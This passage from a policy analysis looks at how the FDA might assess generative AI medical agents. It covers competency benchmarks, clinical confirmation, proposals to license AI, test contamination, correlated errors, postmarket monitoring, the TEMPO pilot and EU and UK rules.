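| Gathering information | Does it ask which "water pill" she takes? |
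| Calculation | Does it take her kidney function into account when it checks the dose? |
| Communication | Does she understand what to do next? |
| Reliability | Does it make the same decision on repeated runs and with different wording? |
| Performance across groups | Does it do as well with patients who have strong accents or read poorly? |
| Agentic skills | Does it notice a failed connection and avoid sending the order twice? |

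The last element, which applies only to agents, also covers whether an agent plans within its safety limits and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

This is still a list, but of ten abilities instead of situations. Each ability covers an unlimited number of cases, so testers can only sample them. The results will be useful if success on the sampled cases predicts success on the others, as examiners assume when they test doctors.

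How testers combine the results also matters. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) notes that a single score for a whole conversation resembles the way supervisors judge a physician's overall care, but doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. A high average could also hide a dangerous weakness. An agent that scores 99% on nine elements and 60% on recognising danger averages 95%, so a regulator would need a separate pass mark for each element.

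### Confirmation with patients and clinicians

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real clinical use, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in rising order of rigour and risk to patients:

- **Retrospective evaluation.** The device processes inputs from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment.** It runs alongside live care, but its outputs do not influence treatment.
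- **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients.
- **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
- **Prospective study.** Researchers follow patients from the start, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. But of the five, only a prospective study is designed to measure what happens to patients after the device influences their care. If a regulator accepted only the first four for an agent that changes prescriptions, it would know very little about actual injuries at release.

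The FDA also has to decide how well a device must perform. It suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice", as DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports. The choice can determine whether a device passes. Suppose the median clinician agrees with the panel in 85% of cases and an agent agrees in 90%. The agent would pass if it had to match the median clinician, but fail if it had to agree with the panel in 95% of cases.

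The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes another possible test, comparing the device with the care patients would probably receive without it, such as a long wait for a specialist or no treatment at all. An agent could pass that test in a county with no cardiologist and still be worse than the cardiologists at a large hospital. Unless the regulator restricted the agent's intended use, the large hospital could buy it too.

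The FDA acknowledges that these studies may not have enough patients for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how developers should set sample sizes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory specialist at a law firm, expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main challenge. She also notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should write the requirements from which they derive a pass mark, and thinks that question should have come first.

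Innolitics hopes to reduce the cost by having physicians label 1,000 reports and a language model judge the next 9,000. The FDA appears open to language models as judges, provided they are independent of the developers of both the device and the foundation model. But 1,000 labelled reports may be too few to check how well the judge catches rare errors. If 1% of them contain a serious error, the judge is tested on only ten such errors. Even if it catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of serious errors in general.

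### Licensing an AI system

Some researchers would extend the comparison with doctors to licensing. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) ask whether it is time to license AI, since a system that handles many clinical tasks independently resembles a practitioner more than a conventional device. Innolitics reports that the work the FDA cites includes a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026). Eglovitch quotes the agency's summary of two licensure proposals, which call for licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

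Unlike a one-time device clearance, a licence could define a scope of practice, expire unless the agent passes its assessment again, and let a board suspend the agent. But regulators might hesitate to suspend a widely used agent, because doing so could leave millions of patients without their usual care on the same day, whereas suspending a doctor means a few thousand patients need another one.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, rejects the idea in its article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The AMA has an interest in keeping medical practice for doctors, but the idea also faces a legal difficulty because US states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry that it will be unclear which regulator is responsible, according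 to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

The US Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants developers to show that a device performs specific tasks safely, such as recognising when to escalate, without implying that it has general, human-like competence. The two positions may be fairly close in practice, because the FDA would also choose tests to suit the device's intended use. Lenz suspects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation.

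### Does the comparison with doctors hold?

The argument for treating agents like doctors rests on three claims: states license doctors without testing them on every case, examinations and supervised practice predict how doctors will later perform, and these methods also predict how agents will later perform.

The first claim is correct. The three US licensing examinations contain about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in total, and no state requires a new doctor to complete 30,000 encounters without a severe harm. A regulator who demanded this of every agent would be setting a standard that no doctor has ever met. But a medical licence does not establish a low harm rate either. Patients also rely on pharmacists, nurses and colleagues to catch a new doctor's mistakes, and on the limit to how many people one doctor can treat.

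There is reasonable evidence that examinations predict performance. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and about 455,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly 3 deaths per 1,000 stays.

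Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Canada who had taken a clinical skills examination with standardised patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had about 38% more complaints filed against them with regulators.

The evidence for supervised practice is weaker. In the study by Gray and colleagues, the ratings that training programmes gave doctors did not predict patients' outcomes. Supervision is still useful, because it also teaches doctors and stops some of their errors. But the finding is a reason to be wary of relying on supervisors' general impressions of an agent.

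The Canadian study may understate how much its examination matters, because doctors had to pass it to get a licence, so researchers can't observe how those who failed would have practised. Still, both studies show only modest differences between large groups of doctors, and a hospital couldn't use either to predict whether a particular doctor will miss a particular drug interaction.

### Examination scores and real users

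The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that examinations predict an agent's performance. When a student correctly answers a question about potassium, the examiner can assume many abilities that the question did not test, such as noticing that the wrong patient's record is open. Testers cannot assume these abilities in an agent, whose answer may change with the patient's tone or the order of the facts.

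An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US licensing examination in 2023, according to DHInsights. Three years later, the best agent in PhysicianBench completed 46% of the tasks when given one attempt at each. PhysicianBench is much harder than an examination. Examination scores are still somewhat informative, since newer models tend to do better on both, but they don't measure most of the work of retrieving records, questioning patients and placing orders.

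The gap can be just as large when a model only gives advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. When the language models were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users often gave the models too little information or did not act on a correct suggestion.

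The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms. But in the study, neither medical benchmarks nor simulated users predicted the failures that occurred with real people. This supports the FDA's view that developers need some confirmation beyond benchmarks, and suggests that it should involve ordinary members of the public who have not learned a script.

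### Leaked questions and repeated attempts

A model may have seen a public test during training. Suppose an agent can correctly answer 80% of new questions, but 300 of a test's 1,000 questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It would score 86% (300 + 560 correct answers) and pass at a threshold of 85%, when it should have failed. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists this contamination as a problem with public tests, along with saturation, where most models score so highly that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

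One remedy the FDA raises is for independent organisations to keep the test cases secret. Secrecy prevents direct leaks, but a developer could still submit version after version until one passes. An unfit agent with a 10% chance of passing by luck would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. US doctors may take each licensing examination at most four times. A regulator could limit agents' attempts in the same way, use new cases each time and require developers to report every failure.

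A pass is also a weaker guide to future performance for an agent than for a doctor. Doctors forget things and pick up bad habits, but they change gradually, while a supplier can replace an agent's foundation model overnight. The FDA is therefore considering repeat benchmarking after such changes, as well as on a fixed schedule.

### One error, repeated across all patients

An agent differs from a doctor most in how many patients its weaknesses affect. Suppose one in 5,000 encounters involves a dangerous drug combination that 2% of doctors would always miss. In 92 million encounters a year, the combination would arise 18,400 times, and doctors would miss it about 368 times.

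Now suppose a licensing examination has the same blind spot for agents, so that a licensed agent has a 2% chance of always missing the combination. The average is again 368 errors a year, but the possible outcomes are very different:

| Who handles the encounters | Likely number of missed combinations |
|---|---|
| Many doctors | About 368 |
| One agent, 98% chance | 0 |
| One agent, 2% chance | 18,400 |

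A licensing board can tolerate an imperfect examination partly because doctors' weaknesses differ. If everyone uses the same agent, any weakness the examination misses could affect them all. Approving several agents would spread the risk, but by less than it appears if they run on similar foundation models.

Repetition can also make errors easier to correct. If an agent misses the interaction, one report can reveal the cause and one update can protect every patient, whereas correcting a doctor who misses it does nothing for other doctors' patients. But someone has to notice the problem, and the update must not create another, which is a good reason to want strong monitoring.

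### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. Developers would rerun benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real encounters, and look for drift. The agency also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those agents.

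Innolitics strongly favours the change. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Companies would also pay for more of the evidence after they had started earning money. The consultancy's clients would benefit from the change, but it is right that a premarket study is a snapshot.

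People outside the industry also support monitoring, though not necessarily as a replacement for earlier evidence. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. She holds vendors responsible for making sure their products keep working, but says that in her experience "that's not always happening". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, is more concerned about chatbots the FDA does not currently oversee, and wants them supervised more closely even if their makers do not market them for health.

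The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine. Under its governance framework for agents, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026). That principle is hard to reconcile with giving an agent broad authority before collecting most of the evidence, but it would allow authority to grow in stages.

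Lenz doubts the FDA will go through with the exchange. Earlier guidance allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks the proposed controls after release may require new legal powers.

Suppose a regulator wants a severe harm rate below 1 in 10,000 but accepts 3,000 encounters without a severe harm before release, instead of 30,000. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, has about a 22% chance of passing. If it passes, it will cause about 50 severe harms a month at 100,000 encounters a month, or one or two if the regulator caps it at 3,000.

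A premarket trial in which the agent acted alone for 30,000 encounters would also injure about 15 patients if nobody stopped it early. Testing before release therefore still puts patients at risk, but they have agreed to take part, researchers follow up each of them, and someone has the authority to stop the trial when injuries appear. Moving some of the testing to after release is defensible if the same conditions apply, with a cap on the number of patients until the evidence improves. Without those conditions, it mostly moves the risk from a few volunteers to many more people who may not know about it, especially since a rise in rare harms can take years to detect.

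Monitoring would also depend on companies that supply foundation models. The FDA proposes a voluntary file in which a supplier could confidentially describe its model's training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application, which could fill some gaps in the safety case for an agent built on another company's model. But the FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information, and asks what would make the file useful.

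The FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice by the deadline or soon after, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Stakeholders were already divided before the discussion paper came out. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that the industry group AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its approval pathways.

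### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange on a small scale. Its digital health pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the participants include makers of generative AI devices. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

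Such a pilot can show fairly quickly whether patients improve, because depression and anxiety scores often change within weeks and a few hundred patients may be enough. It will show much less about rare harms. If 2,000 patients used an agent and none came to severe harm because of it, the true rate of severe harm could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 670 patients, and even that assumes the company found out about every case.

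Outside the pilot, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. UpDoc, the insulin product cleared in December 2025, seems to contradict this, but the agency may not count it because fixed rules, not a language model, calculate the dose. Either way, the FDA has little experience of authorising the kind of agent that ADVOCATE is supposed to submit by about September 2028.

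### Rules in the EU and the UK

The European Union relies more on approval before release. Under its medical device rules, most software that guides treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the product and its clinical evidence. The required scrutiny depends mainly on how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient, which is one of the FDA's two scales, and less on how independently the software acts.

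Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* explains that the EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including data governance, transparency and, again, independent assessment. The Act also requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which may be difficult for an agent meant to act without approval. These requirements were to begin in 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

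Britain accepts many devices that the EU has approved. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to monitor their devices more actively after release and report serious incidents within 15 days. Through its AI Airlock programme, the British regulator works with developers to test AI devices under supervision and find gaps in the rules. At a Boston conference in October 2026, American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
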